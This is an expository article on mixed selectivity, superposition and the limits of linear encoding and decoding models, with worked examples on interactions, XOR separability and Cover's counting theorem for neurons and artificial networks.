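# Mixed selectivity, superposition and the limits of linear encoding models

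## Units, variables, and encoding and decoding models

Mixed selectivity is the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated properties, such as an object's colour and its shape, or a picture and the task an animal is doing with it. Superposition is a related arrangement, best known from artificial neural networks, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Both make it harder to study what a network represents, because the standard tools are simple. Researchers inspect neurons one at a time or fit linear models, which predict one quantity as a weighted sum of others. These tools recover some codes completely but miss a good part of others.

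Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, trace the practice of studying single neurons to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the primary visual cortex that fired to single visual features. Later recordings suggest that neurons tuned to one thing sit mainly where signals enter the sensory systems and where they leave the motor systems, and that most neurons in much of the remaining cortex respond to several things. This idea was slow to gain acceptance, and at a major meeting a critic accused one of the researchers of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge". People who study artificial networks ran into the same difficulty. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare mixed selectivity with polysemanticity, in which an artificial neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

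### Units, activity vectors, variables and features

A unit is anything whose response a researcher can record as one number per input. It may be a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a voxel, which is a small block of brain tissue in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a voxel gives something close to a local average over many neurons. A voxel may therefore respond to both colour and shape even if each of its neurons responds to only one of them.

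Recording $n$ units while the network processes one input gives a list of $n$ numbers, the activity vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Comparing whole vectors can reveal patterns that are not apparent in the responses of single units. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) describes recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques that viewed colour patches on different backgrounds. When the backgrounds differ, two physically identical patches can look different to people, and a patch can look more like a physically different one than like an identical one. The activity vectors across the recorded neurons corresponded more closely to how the patches look than to their physical colour.

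A variable is a property that the experimenter names, such as colour, task rule or the topic of a text. A feature is a property that the network itself is supposed to represent, whether or not anyone has named it. The literature uses these terms more loosely. He and colleagues define features as meaningful and interpretable representations, such as an edge detector or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and note that features do not correspond to single artificial neurons where polysemanticity occurs. Requiring features to be interpretable seems too strong, since a network could well represent something for which people have no word.

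As a running example, suppose an animal or a network sees objects that are green or red, and circular or square. Colour is $c$ (0 for green, 1 for red) and shape is $s$ (0 for circle, 1 for square). These two binary variables give four conditions, and so four activity vectors if we ignore noise.

### Encoding models and decoding models

An encoding model predicts the responses of units from variables or features. In its linear form, the predicted response of unit $i$ is

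$$\hat r_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the value of variable $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that variable for that unit, and $b_i$ is a baseline. For the coloured shapes this is just $\hat r_i = b_i + w_{i1}c + w_{i2}s$. A decoding model, which machine-learning researchers usually call a probe, runs the other way and predicts a variable from the responses:

$$\hat x_j = a_j + \sum_i v_{ij}\,r_i .$$

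If the variable has two values, the decoder compares this sum with a threshold and returns one of two labels. The threshold corresponds to a flat boundary through the space of activity vectors, with "red" on one side and "green" on the other. In both kinds of model, the researcher chooses weights that minimize error on training examples, often adding a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting noise.

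In a linear encoding model, only the step from predictors to responses has to be linear. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, fit linear models to fMRI data from people watching short film clips. One set of predictors consists of labels that people wrote by hand for the objects and actions in each two-second block, and another consists of measures of motion that a bank of filters computes from the film. The step from pixels to a label such as "dog" is far from linear, and the predictors can even be the outputs of a deep network's layer. Whether a linear encoding model fails therefore depends on the choice of variables. If a model with only colour and shape cannot predict a unit's responses, adding a predictor for "red square" can make them easy to predict, but it is hard to know which combinations to add.

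Reading a code one unit at a time means giving each unit's response a meaning on its own, such as red for a neuron or faces for a voxel. An encoding model for a single voxel lets several variables contribute to the response, but it still describes units separately. A decoder combines units, and it can extract information in ways that inspecting single units would not suggest. Suppose unit 1 responds with $r_1 = c + \eta$, where $c$ is colour and $\eta$ is noise, and unit 2 picks up only the same noise, so $r_2 = \eta$. Unit 2 carries no information about colour on its own, but $r_1 - r_2 = c$, so the best decoder gives unit 2 a weight of $-1$ and reads colour perfectly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a pair of voxels like this to warn against treating decoder weights as a map of where information is located. An informative voxel can also get a weight of zero when a neighbour carries the same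 signal.

Replacing the predictors $c$ and $s$ with $c+s$ and $c-s$ doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised linear encoding model, because each pair consists of weighted sums of the other. A good fit therefore supports every equivalent set of predictors and cannot single out the set the researcher chose. Kriegeskorte and Douglas, borrowing a term from Diedrichsen, use "feature fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a good fit favours the chosen set. A penalty on the weights reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it.

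### Scores, held-out data and the noise ceiling

The usual score is explained variance, or $R^2$. If $r_t$ is a unit's response to input $t$, $\hat r_t$ the prediction and $\bar r$ the mean response, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r)^2}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. On new data a bad model can score below 0.

A model must be tested on new data because a model with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training set. New trials with the same pictures are not enough to test whether activity distinguishes cats from dogs in general. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe, one picture of a cat and one of a dog already produce different activity in the retina, so a decoder that tells those two pictures apart on new trials proves very little. Adding more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in training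 and testing. The decoder must be trained on pictures of some cats and dogs and tested on pictures of others.

Even a perfect model misses the part of a response that changes when the same input appears again. The best score that this variability allows is the noise ceiling. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance that the inputs cause, $\sigma_\eta^2$ the noise variance in one presentation, and $n$ the number of presentations that the experimenter averages. For long recordings in which the noise-free response stays the same across presentations, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the highest reachable correlation between prediction and response as

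$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}} .$$

The ceiling on $R^2$ is the square of the ceiling on the correlation. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the maximum correlation for a single presentation is about 0.45 and the maximum $R^2$ is 0.20. Averaging sixteen presentations raises these to 0.89 and 0.80. An $R^2$ of only 0.16 on single presentations would therefore be 80% of what any model could explain.

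Researchers sometimes divide a correlation by the ceiling that belongs to $R^2$, which distorts the result. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, a study of fMRI responses to images, avoids this by squaring each voxel's correlation before dividing by the ceiling. The ceiling is also an estimate. Maier and colleagues find that common estimators set it too low when the underlying response differs between people or drifts between sessions, which inflates the model's normalized score. Where only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. Artificial networks mostly avoid this problem because, with fixed weights, they usually give the same response to the same input, so any shortfall comes from the encoding model or its choice of variables.

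### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Here are the responses of three invented neurons to the coloured shapes, in spikes per second.

| Condition | $c$ | $s$ | Neuron A: pure | Neuron B: linear mixed | Neuron C: nonlinear mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

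Neuron A has pure selectivity because its response, $2+8c$, depends on colour alone. Neuron B has linear mixed selectivity because its response, $2+4c+4s$, is a sum of separate effects of $c$ and $s$. Neuron C has nonlinear mixed selectivity because its response is $2+8cs$, and no weighted sum of $c$ and $s$ plus a constant reproduces its column. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, express the same definition statistically, as an interaction between two variables in a measured response.

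An easy test for nonlinear mixing is to measure the effect of one variable at each value of the other and see whether it changes. Going from green to red adds 4 spikes per second to neuron B whether the object is a circle or a square, so B mixes color and shape linearly. For neuron C, the same change adds nothing for circles and 8 spikes per second for squares, so C mixes them nonlinearly. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* applies this test to cells recorded during a navigation task with two successive cues. The mixed cells were much like neuron C, with about six times as much activity for one combination of cues as for the others. Responding to a single combination is the most striking form of nonlinear mixing, but a neuron that prefers red for both shapes, and more strongly for squares, also mixes nonlinearly.

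Neurons B and C can differ only in their firing threshold. In Tye and colleagues' account, a neuron receives one input current for each of two variables and fires in proportion to how far their total exceeds a threshold. If each current is either 0 or 4, a threshold of 0 gives the four responses 0, 4, 4 and 8, which are the sums of the inputs. With a threshold of 4, the responses are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the neuron fires only when both inputs arrive together.

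Neuron B is ambiguous on its own, since a response of 6 could mean a green square or a red circle. But a linear decoder that also has neuron A can recover the shape exactly, as $s = r_B/4 - r_A/8 - 1/4$. Linear mixing therefore makes individual neurons hard to interpret, but linear models still work. The linear encoding model fails for neuron C, whose response is not a weighted sum of colour and shape. The best weighted sum still captures two thirds of its variation over the four conditions, so a fairly high $R^2$ is poor evidence that a code is linear.

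All these labels depend on which variables the experimenter tried. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that a neuron that looks pure may be a mixed one that nobody has tested enough. They also criticize the term "variable" as vague. A neuron tuned to a position in space looks pure if position counts as one variable and mixed if the horizontal and vertical coordinates count as two. The same ambiguity affects counts of mixed units in artificial networks. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* sorts the mixed units of a trained network into four types. About 21.6% of units respond to both the task rule and the stimulus, which is mixing on any definition. Another 11.3% respond to both red and green stimuli, which is mixing only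 if red and green are two variables rather than two values of one. Tye and colleagues require the variables to be statistically independent, which at least rules out the worst confusions, such as an experiment in which every red object is square and no recording could separate neuron A from neuron C.

### Presence, linear readability and use

It takes different evidence to show that information is present, that a linear model can read it, and that the network uses it, but people are tempted to conclude all three when a decoder succeeds.

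The weakest claim is that information is present. Information about colour is present if responses differ reliably between red and green in any way. An encoding model can show this as well as a decoding model can. Failing to decode the information proves less than succeeding, because a decoder can miss information in a format it cannot use.

Linear readability concerns the format of information. The retina holds the visual information that the rest of the brain uses to tell cats from dogs, but its activity vectors for the two animals are so tangled that no flat boundary separates them. Neuroscientists sometimes call information "explicit" when a linear decoder can extract it, on the reasoning that a single downstream neuron could do the same by summing its inputs and applying a threshold. Linear decoders often perform better than chance but far from perfectly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note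 that the errors may then come from noise and unrecorded neurons, or from the code itself.

Whether a network uses a decoded variable depends on what the rest of the network does with it. The experimenter fits the decoder's weights, and downstream neurons may not have similar ones. The evidence for use is stronger when a decoder predicts an animal's behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than the stimulus it was shown. Changing the activity and observing the effect provides even stronger evidence. Kriegeskorte and Douglas cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, influenced how subjects categorised faces. In an artificial network, a researcher can change the activity vector directly and observe the output.

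Most problems with linear and unit-by-unit readings have three sources. First, variables can interact within a unit, as colour and shape do in neuron C. Second, features can have overlapping directions in the space of activity vectors, as they must when there are more features than dimensions, so a reading of one feature picks up interference from the others. Third, a variable can lie along a curve. For example, if the activity vectors for compass headings form a circle, no weighted sum of the responses gives the heading itself.

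## Interactions that a linear encoding model misses in a single unit

### Main effects and interaction

Averaging a unit's response over many presentations of each coloured shape leaves four numbers, one per condition. Let $\mu_{cs}$ be the mean response to colour $c$ and shape $s$. It always splits into

$$\mu_{cs} = m + \alpha_c + \beta_s + \gamma_{cs}.$$

Here $m$ is the grand mean, the average of the four numbers. The main effect of colour, $\alpha_c$, is the average response to that colour over both shapes, minus $m$, and the main effect of shape, $\beta_s$, is defined in the same way. The interaction, $\gamma_{cs}$, is what remains of each response after subtracting these three terms. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, apply this split to recordings from monkeys and rats, and point out that factorial analysis of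 variance (ANOVA), the standard statistical treatment of experiments that combine several variables, uses the same one. A linear encoding model with only colour and shape as predictors, which statisticians call additive, can fit $m$, $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_s$ but has no term for $\gamma_{cs}$.

An example neuron fires at mean rates of 5, 10, 10 and 30 spikes per second for the four combinations of two colours and two shapes. It averages 7.5 for green objects and 20 for red ones, which are 6.25 below and above the grand mean of 13.75. Shape has an effect of the same size.

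| Condition | Mean rate | Best additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 5 | 1.25 | +3.75 |
| Green square | 10 | 13.75 | −3.75 |
| Red circle | 10 | 13.75 | −3.75 |
| Red square | 30 | 26.25 | +3.75 |

If every condition has the same number of trials, the colour, shape and interaction effects are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Colour and shape contribute $6.25^2 \approx 39.1$ each and the interaction $3.75^2 \approx 14.1$, for a total of 92.2. The interaction therefore accounts for about 15% of the variance between conditions, and the additive model reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.85. Despite this fit, the model predicts that red adds 12.5 spikes per second for either shape, when it really adds 5 for circles and 20 for squares. The error is even easier to overlook on noisy single trials, because if noise limits a perfect model to an $R^2$ of 0.20, the additive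 model still reaches 0.17.

A neuron could compute the exclusive-or function (XOR), firing at 10 spikes per second when the object is red or square but not both, and at 2 otherwise. Its average response is 6 for red, green, circles and squares alike, so both main effects are zero. The additive model predicts 6 for every object and explains none of the differences between responses. Someone who studied colour and shape separately would conclude that the neuron ignores both. *Interactions across Multiple Stimulus Dimensions in Primary Auditory Cortex* describes a milder case, in two neurons that both respond to the frequency and intensity of a sound. The first neuron's responses to combinations follow its two separate tuning curves, while the second has a significant interaction and its responses to combinations are not obviously related to its separate curves.

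With the product $cs$ as an extra predictor, the linear model fits the rates 5, 10, 10 and 30 exactly, as $5+5c+5s+15cs$. The product has the largest weight even though the interaction accounts for the least variance, because the weights depend on how the researcher codes the variables. When they are coded as 0 and 1, the 5 in front of $c$ is the effect of colour on circles alone. Coding them as $-1$ and $+1$ instead gives $13.75+6.25c'+6.25s'+3.75c's'$ for the same rates. The share of variance is a better guide to how strongly a unit mixes two variables than the raw weights.

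The share of variance still depends on how often each condition occurs, which experimenters cannot fully control when the animal's own choice is one of the variables. If green circles and red squares come up on 100 trials each and the other two conditions on 10 each, the additive model's $R^2$ for our neuron rises from 0.85 to 0.97, because it now misses the common conditions by only 0.7 spikes per second and the rare ones by 6.8. Kobak and colleagues avoid this dependence on trial counts by averaging within each condition first and then counting all conditions equally. Time can also inflate the score. In the four experiments they reanalysed, 65–90% of the signal variance came from changes in firing during the trial that were the same in every condition, so a model with time as a predictor could do well while getting the effects of stimuli and choices wrong.

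Describing a task with different variables can remove an interaction altogether. In one experiment, rats smelled an odour that told them which of two ports, left or right, would give them water. A neuron that responds to reward fires when the rat chooses the port indicated by the odour and stays quiet when it chooses the other, which is XOR with the responses swapped. This is a pure interaction between odour and choice, but it becomes pure selectivity when reward is used as the variable. Interactions between odour and choice were the most prominent signals that differed between conditions. In another experiment, monkeys saw a square and later a second one, either in the same place or opposite. The strong interactions between the first square's location and whether the second matched it turned out to be the location of the second square.

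### Interactions that depend on the response scale

Suppose a neuron's mean rate is 4 spikes per second for a green circle, 8 for a red circle, 8 for a green square and 16 for a red square. Changing the colour from green to red adds 4 spikes per second for circles and 8 for squares, so colour and shape interact. On a base-2 logarithmic scale the responses are 2, 3, 3 and 4. The interaction disappears because red doubles the rate for either shape, which adds 1 to its logarithm. The additive model has an $R^2$ of 0.95 for the rates and 1 for their logarithms.

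Genetics has the best evidence on how often an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effects of genetic scores differ between men and women, using 32 traits from UK Biobank, a large health database. The interaction for height was highly significant in centimetres ($p = 2\times10^{-29}$) but not on a log scale ($p = 0.09$), as one would expect if a genetic variant makes everyone taller by the same percentage. Of 188 significant interactions with sex, 23% lost significance on a log scale and 46% on at least one of the power scales tested. The interactions for testosterone mostly remained. Losing significance does not show that an effect is zero, but these are large samples. Psychologists face the same problem with memory. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates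 how two manipulations can have additive effects on the strength of a memory and still interact in the probability of recall.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the responses. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the rule from measurement theory. If the response is plotted against shape, with one line for each colour, some order-preserving rescaling can remove the interaction when the lines do not cross, but none can when they do. The lines cross for XOR, because red raises the response to circles and lowers the response to squares on every such scale. The interaction in the responses 5, 10, 10 and 30 is removable in principle. Taking logarithms does not remove it, but on the scale $-1/\sqrt{r}$ red adds nearly the same amount for both shapes, 0.131 for circles and 0.134 for squares. However, there is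 no obvious reason to measure a neuron's response on that scale.

The rule needs an exception for ties. Neuron C from the earlier table fires at 2, 2, 2 and 10. Its lines touch without crossing, but after any rescaling that keeps 10 above 2, red still changes the neuron's response to squares and not to circles. Because of its firing threshold, the neuron responds to different amounts of input at the same low rate, and no rescaling of the output can separate those amounts.

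A smooth, accelerating output function, in which each extra bit of input adds more spikes than the last, creates interactions in one direction only. *The geometry of G × E* proves this for genetic effects, and the same argument applies to neurons. Suppose that red, square and large each raise a neuron's response on their own. If red and square together raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects, but red and large together raise it by less, a single accelerating function of an additive input cannot explain both.

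Which scale to use depends on the question. The log scale may better describe how a neuron combines its inputs. But a downstream neuron receives spikes, not logarithms of firing rates, so an interaction in the rates affects what it can read with a weighted sum. The logarithm is also undefined when the neuron is silent, and it generally does not make a response additive if the response is a product plus another term. Rentzeperis and colleagues cite such a model of visual neurons, in which the response to a coloured form is the neuron's average response plus the product of a colour pattern and a form pattern. The best description can also change within a trial. *Multiplicative joint coding in preparatory activity for reaching sequence* compares additive and multiplicative models of neurons in the motor cortex of macaques that made two reaches in a row. For one example neuron, the multiplicative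 model worked better while the monkey prepared, and the additive model worked better around the movement.

### The number of interactions and the data they need

With $n$ binary variables there are $2^n$ conditions, each with a mean response. The grand mean and $2^n-1$ effects describe these means fully. The effects are of three kinds: $n$ main effects, $n(n-1)/2$ interactions between pairs, and interactions among three or more variables. In a three-way interaction, the interaction between two variables depends on the third.

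| Binary variables | Main effects | Pairwise interactions | Higher interactions | All effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 968 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,365 | 1,048,575 |

The higher interactions are not always small. Taylor and Xu mention the "grandmother cell", which responds only to a full conjunction, such as female, actress and blonde-haired. If all combinations of the $n$ variables are equally common, every main effect and interaction accounts for the same share of such a cell's variance, so the additive model's $R^2$ is $n/(2^n-1)$. This is 0.67 for two variables, 0.43 for three and 0.01 for ten.

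Ten trials for each combination of ten binary variables make 10,240 trials, which at three seconds each would take eight and a half hours. Some combinations may also never occur. In an experiment with mixtures of two odours, Kobak and colleagues had to leave out the pure odours because the rats made essentially no mistakes with them, so there were no wrong choices to analyse. They suggest that a linear model fitted to the existing conditions could fill such gaps, but this assumes that the missing conditions contain no interaction. If nobody records the red square in our 5, 10, 10 and 30 example, the additive model fits the other three conditions perfectly and predicts 15 for the red square, half the true rate.

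Even when every combination of conditions has been recorded, a small interaction takes more data to detect than a large main effect. With balanced trials, the estimates of the main effect (6.25) and the interaction (3.75) are equally noisy, so detecting the interaction with the same confidence takes $(6.25/3.75)^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many trials. The shape of the interaction also affects how easy it is to detect. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* cites an example in which a study is nearly three times as likely to detect a crossing interaction as a non-crossing one, with the same sample size and the same largest difference between two conditions.

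In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran an ANOVA on each neuron and counted it as nonlinear if the interaction was significant at the 5% level. By this test, 8.7% of neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were nonlinear, compared with 4.4% in the posterior parietal cortex. The latter is no more than chance would produce. But a neuron that fails the test may still have an interaction that there were too few trials to detect.

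A penalty on large weights, also called regularisation, helps when there are many weights and few data. Ridge regression, the most common form, chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2 + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2 ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that this is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. A researcher who expects interactions to be smaller than main effects can give them a narrower curve, a variant known as Tikhonov regularisation. With balanced trials and variables coded as $-1$ and $+1$, each weight shrinks by the factor

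$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/N},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the prior, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $N$ the total number of trials.

Suppose the noise variance is 100, and the prior variance is 25 for main effects and 6.25 for interactions. If the unpenalised estimates from 16 trials are exactly right, the prior shrinks the main effects from 6.25 to 5 and the interaction from 3.75 to about 1.9. With 1,600 trials, the prior hardly matters, and the interaction estimate is 3.71. Shrinkage makes estimates of real interactions somewhat less accurate, but it stops hundreds of unnecessary weights from fitting noise. Researchers usually set its strength by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out trials.

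A prior still cannot replace data from conditions that nobody recorded. If the neuron computes XOR, a prior that favours small interactions is wrong, and overcoming it takes more data. Nonlinear encoding models such as small neural networks restrict the problem differently, by learning a limited number of useful combinations instead of giving every possible combination its own weight.

### Linear encoding and linear decoding are separate properties

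Interactions limit linear encoding, but they do not alone determine whether features can be decoded linearly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call the encoding property linear representation and the decoding property linear accessibility, and observe that earlier work often treated the two as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activity vector is a sum $\sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is a fixed direction. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature $i$, a linear probe with weights $b_i$ outputs approximately $z_i$.

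Here is a small code for each of the four cases. In each code, every coloured shape has a different activity vector, so the vector fully determines both colour and shape.

| Responses | Green circle | Green square | Red circle | Red square | Linear encoding | Linear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1=c+s$, $r_2=1+c-s$ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| $r=c+2s$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
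| $r=3c+2s-4cs$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| $r_1=cs$, $r_2=c(1-s)$, $r_3=s(1-c)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | No | Yes |

In the first code both units respond to both variables, but each variable can still be recovered from the two responses, as $c=(r_1+r_2-1)/2$ and $s=(r_1-r_2+1)/2$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that rotating a code with perpendicular feature directions can make every unit look mixed. Recovering the variables does not require perpendicular feature directions, because a probe for shape can ignore colour as long as the probe itself is perpendicular to the colour direction. For neurons A and B in the earlier table, the colour direction is $(8,4)$ and the shape direction is $(0,4)$, about 63 degrees apart. The weights that recovered shape from these neurons, $(-1/8,\,1/4)$, give 0 for the colour direction and 1 for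 the shape direction.

The second code has only one unit for two variables, so a probe like that is impossible. A threshold between 1 and 2 still separates circles from squares. But the colours alternate between green and red as the response rises from 0 to 3, so no threshold separates them, and the best linear readout has an $R^2$ of only 0.2 for colour. The rule that odd responses mean red recovers colour perfectly, but it is not linear. An encoding model would still fit this unit perfectly.

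The third code also gives a different response to each condition, but no threshold on that response separates the values of either variable. The additive encoding model also fits it poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.2.

In the last code, each unit responds to only one combination: red squares ($r_1$), red circles ($r_2$) or green squares ($r_3$). An additive model misses a third of each unit's variance, as it did for neuron C. Yet colour is exactly $r_1+r_2$ and shape is exactly $r_1+r_3$, because the interactions cancel in the sums. A linear encoding model can therefore fit every unit poorly even when a linear decoder reads both variables perfectly from all the units together. The sum $r_2+r_3$ also gives the XOR of colour and shape, which no linear decoder can read from units that all encode colour and shape linearly.

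## How nonlinear mixing makes variables linearly separable

### The XOR of colour and shape

An animal that must press the left button for red objects under one rule and the right button under another has to compute the XOR of colour and rule. Many tasks in which the correct response depends on context have this form. A readout that computes the XOR of colour and shape must respond only to red circles and green squares.

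Suppose every unit in a network has pure or linear mixed selectivity. Changing the colour from green to red then moves the activity vector by the same step $a$ whether the object is a circle or a square, and changing the shape from circle to square moves it by the same step $b$ for either colour. If the activity vector for a green circle is $r_0$, the vectors for a red circle, a green square and a red square are $r_0+a$, $r_0+b$ and $r_0+a+b$. These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, so they lie in a plane however many units the network has.

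The two groups that XOR divides sit at opposite corners of the parallelogram, so no flat boundary can separate them. To see why, let $f$ be any weighted sum of the responses. Because the diagonals of a parallelogram share a midpoint,

$$f(\text{green circle})+f(\text{red square})=f(\text{green square})+f(\text{red circle}).$$

A decoder with threshold $\theta$ would need both terms on the right to exceed $\theta$ and both terms on the left to be below it, so the two sides could not be equal.

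Now suppose one unit responds to colour, $r_1=c$, another to shape, $r_2=s$, and a third, conjunctive unit only to red squares, $r_3=cs$. The activity vectors are $(0,0,0)$ for green circles, $(0,1,0)$ for green squares, $(1,0,0)$ for red circles and $(1,1,1)$ for red squares. The conjunctive unit moves the red-square point off the plane of the other three, so the four points form a tetrahedron. The weighted sum $r_1+r_2-2r_3$ then equals the XOR of colour and shape. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, give a similar example with the loudness of a sound and the contrast of a picture, and argue that the brain gains this linear separability from neurons that are hard to interpret.

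Any interaction lifts the fourth point off the plane, but a weak one lifts it only slightly. If the third unit's response is $g\,cs$, the gap between the two XOR groups is $g/\sqrt{4+2g^2}$. This is 0.41 for $g=1$ and only 0.05 for $g=0.1$, while the gap between red and green stays at 1. Noise that hardly affects a readout of colour can therefore ruin a readout of XOR. Noise also moves points off the plane, and Fusi and colleagues warn that a decoder can fit a boundary to these accidental displacements and then fail on new trials.

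### Counting dichotomies

XOR is one of $2^4=16$ dichotomies of the four conditions, counting swapped labels separately. Two of the 16 put every condition in the same group, eight single out one condition, four divide the conditions by colour or by shape, and two are XOR. With a pure code, a linear decoder can separate all but the two XOR dichotomies.

The share of separable dichotomies falls quickly as variables are added.

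| Binary variables | Conditions | Dichotomies | Linearly separable in a pure code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

If no variable's direction is a weighted sum of the others, linear mixing only rotates, stretches or skews the arrangement of points, so it gives the same counts.

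All dichotomies are separable when the activity vectors are affinely independent, meaning none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. A set of $p$ such points spans $p-1$ dimensions. A linear decoder then has $p-1$ weights and a threshold, which are enough to assign any output to each of the $p$ conditions. The four corners of the tetrahedron are affinely independent, so all 16 of their dichotomies are separable. The eight conditions formed by three binary variables need seven dimensions, but a pure code for those variables has only three.

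The shortfall grows with the number of values each variable can take. Fusi and colleagues note that two variables with $k$ values each have $k^2$ combinations, while purely selective neurons span at most $2k-2$ dimensions, even with a separate neuron for every value. For example, ten colours and ten shapes make 100 conditions, which need 99 dimensions to be affinely independent, but purely selective neurons span at most 18.

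Between these extremes, a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of separable dichotomies of $p$ points in $d$ dimensions:

$$C(p,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

The formula applies to points in general position. In two dimensions this means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions also that no four lie on a plane. The corners of a square meet this condition, and the formula correctly gives $2(1+3+3)=14$. For eight points in three dimensions it gives 128 separable dichotomies, but the cube allows only 104 because twelve planes (six faces and six diagonal cuts) each contain four corners. If we nudged the corners slightly into general position, each of these sets of four would become a very thin tetrahedron, and a boundary could pass through it to separate XOR. That boundary would have to lie almost in the original plane, which fixes the labels of the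 other four corners. Each plane therefore removes only two dichotomies, one for each XOR labelling, which accounts for the difference of 24.

The share of separable dichotomies, $C(p,d)/2^p$, equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half when $p=2(d+1)$, and with many points it changes steeply around there. The notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give the approximation

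$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\left(N\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{2}}\right)\right],$$

where $N=d+1$ if the decoder has a threshold and erf is the error function, which describes areas under a bell curve. For 100 conditions, 39 dimensions make about 2% of the dichotomies separable and 59 make about 98% separable. In the 18 dimensions of the pure code for ten colours and ten shapes, the share is below one in ten billion. Even this is generous, since points outside general position have fewer separable dichotomies than the formula gives.

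In machine learning, a decoder shatters a set of points if it can separate every dichotomy of them. Neuroscientists have adapted this idea to noisy recordings with a measure called shattering dimensionality. They train a linear decoder on each dichotomy that divides the conditions into two equal groups, test it on held-out trials, and average the accuracies. Despite its name, the measure is a percentage, not a number of dimensions. An older measure, used on recordings from monkeys, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of separable dichotomies, which equals the number of conditions when all dichotomies are separable.

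Four coloured shapes have three balanced dichotomies: colour, shape and XOR. With a pure code and very little noise, a linear decoder classifies colour and shape correctly, and it can get three of the four conditions right for XOR by separating one condition from the other three. Average accuracy can therefore reach 92% even though XOR is not linearly separable. The average is harder to inflate with more variables. Three binary variables give eight conditions, which form the corners of a cube and have 35 balanced dichotomies (not counting swapped labels). Only 7 of these are linearly separable. Three are the variables themselves, and the other four are majority votes, such as whether an object has at least two of the properties red, square and large.

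### Random connections as a source of mixing

A network does not have to know in advance which combinations a task will require. Tye and colleagues trace this idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network from the 1950s. Its original version had a middle layer of units with random connections to the inputs. The response of unit $i$ in such a layer is

$$h_i=\phi\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j-\theta_i\Big),$$

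where the weights $w_{ij}$ and threshold $\theta_i$ are random and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, such as a step from 0 to 1. Only the weights from this layer to the output have to be learned.

Few random units are needed to make XOR separable. If colour and shape are coded as $-1$ and $+1$, and each unit's two weights and threshold are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, about 35% of the units respond to exactly one or exactly three of the four conditions. These units all mix colour and shape nonlinearly. Another 43% respond to colour alone or shape alone, and the rest respond to all four conditions or none. If the decoder also has the original colour and shape units, one nonlinearly mixed unit is enough, and ten random units include at least one about 99% of the time.

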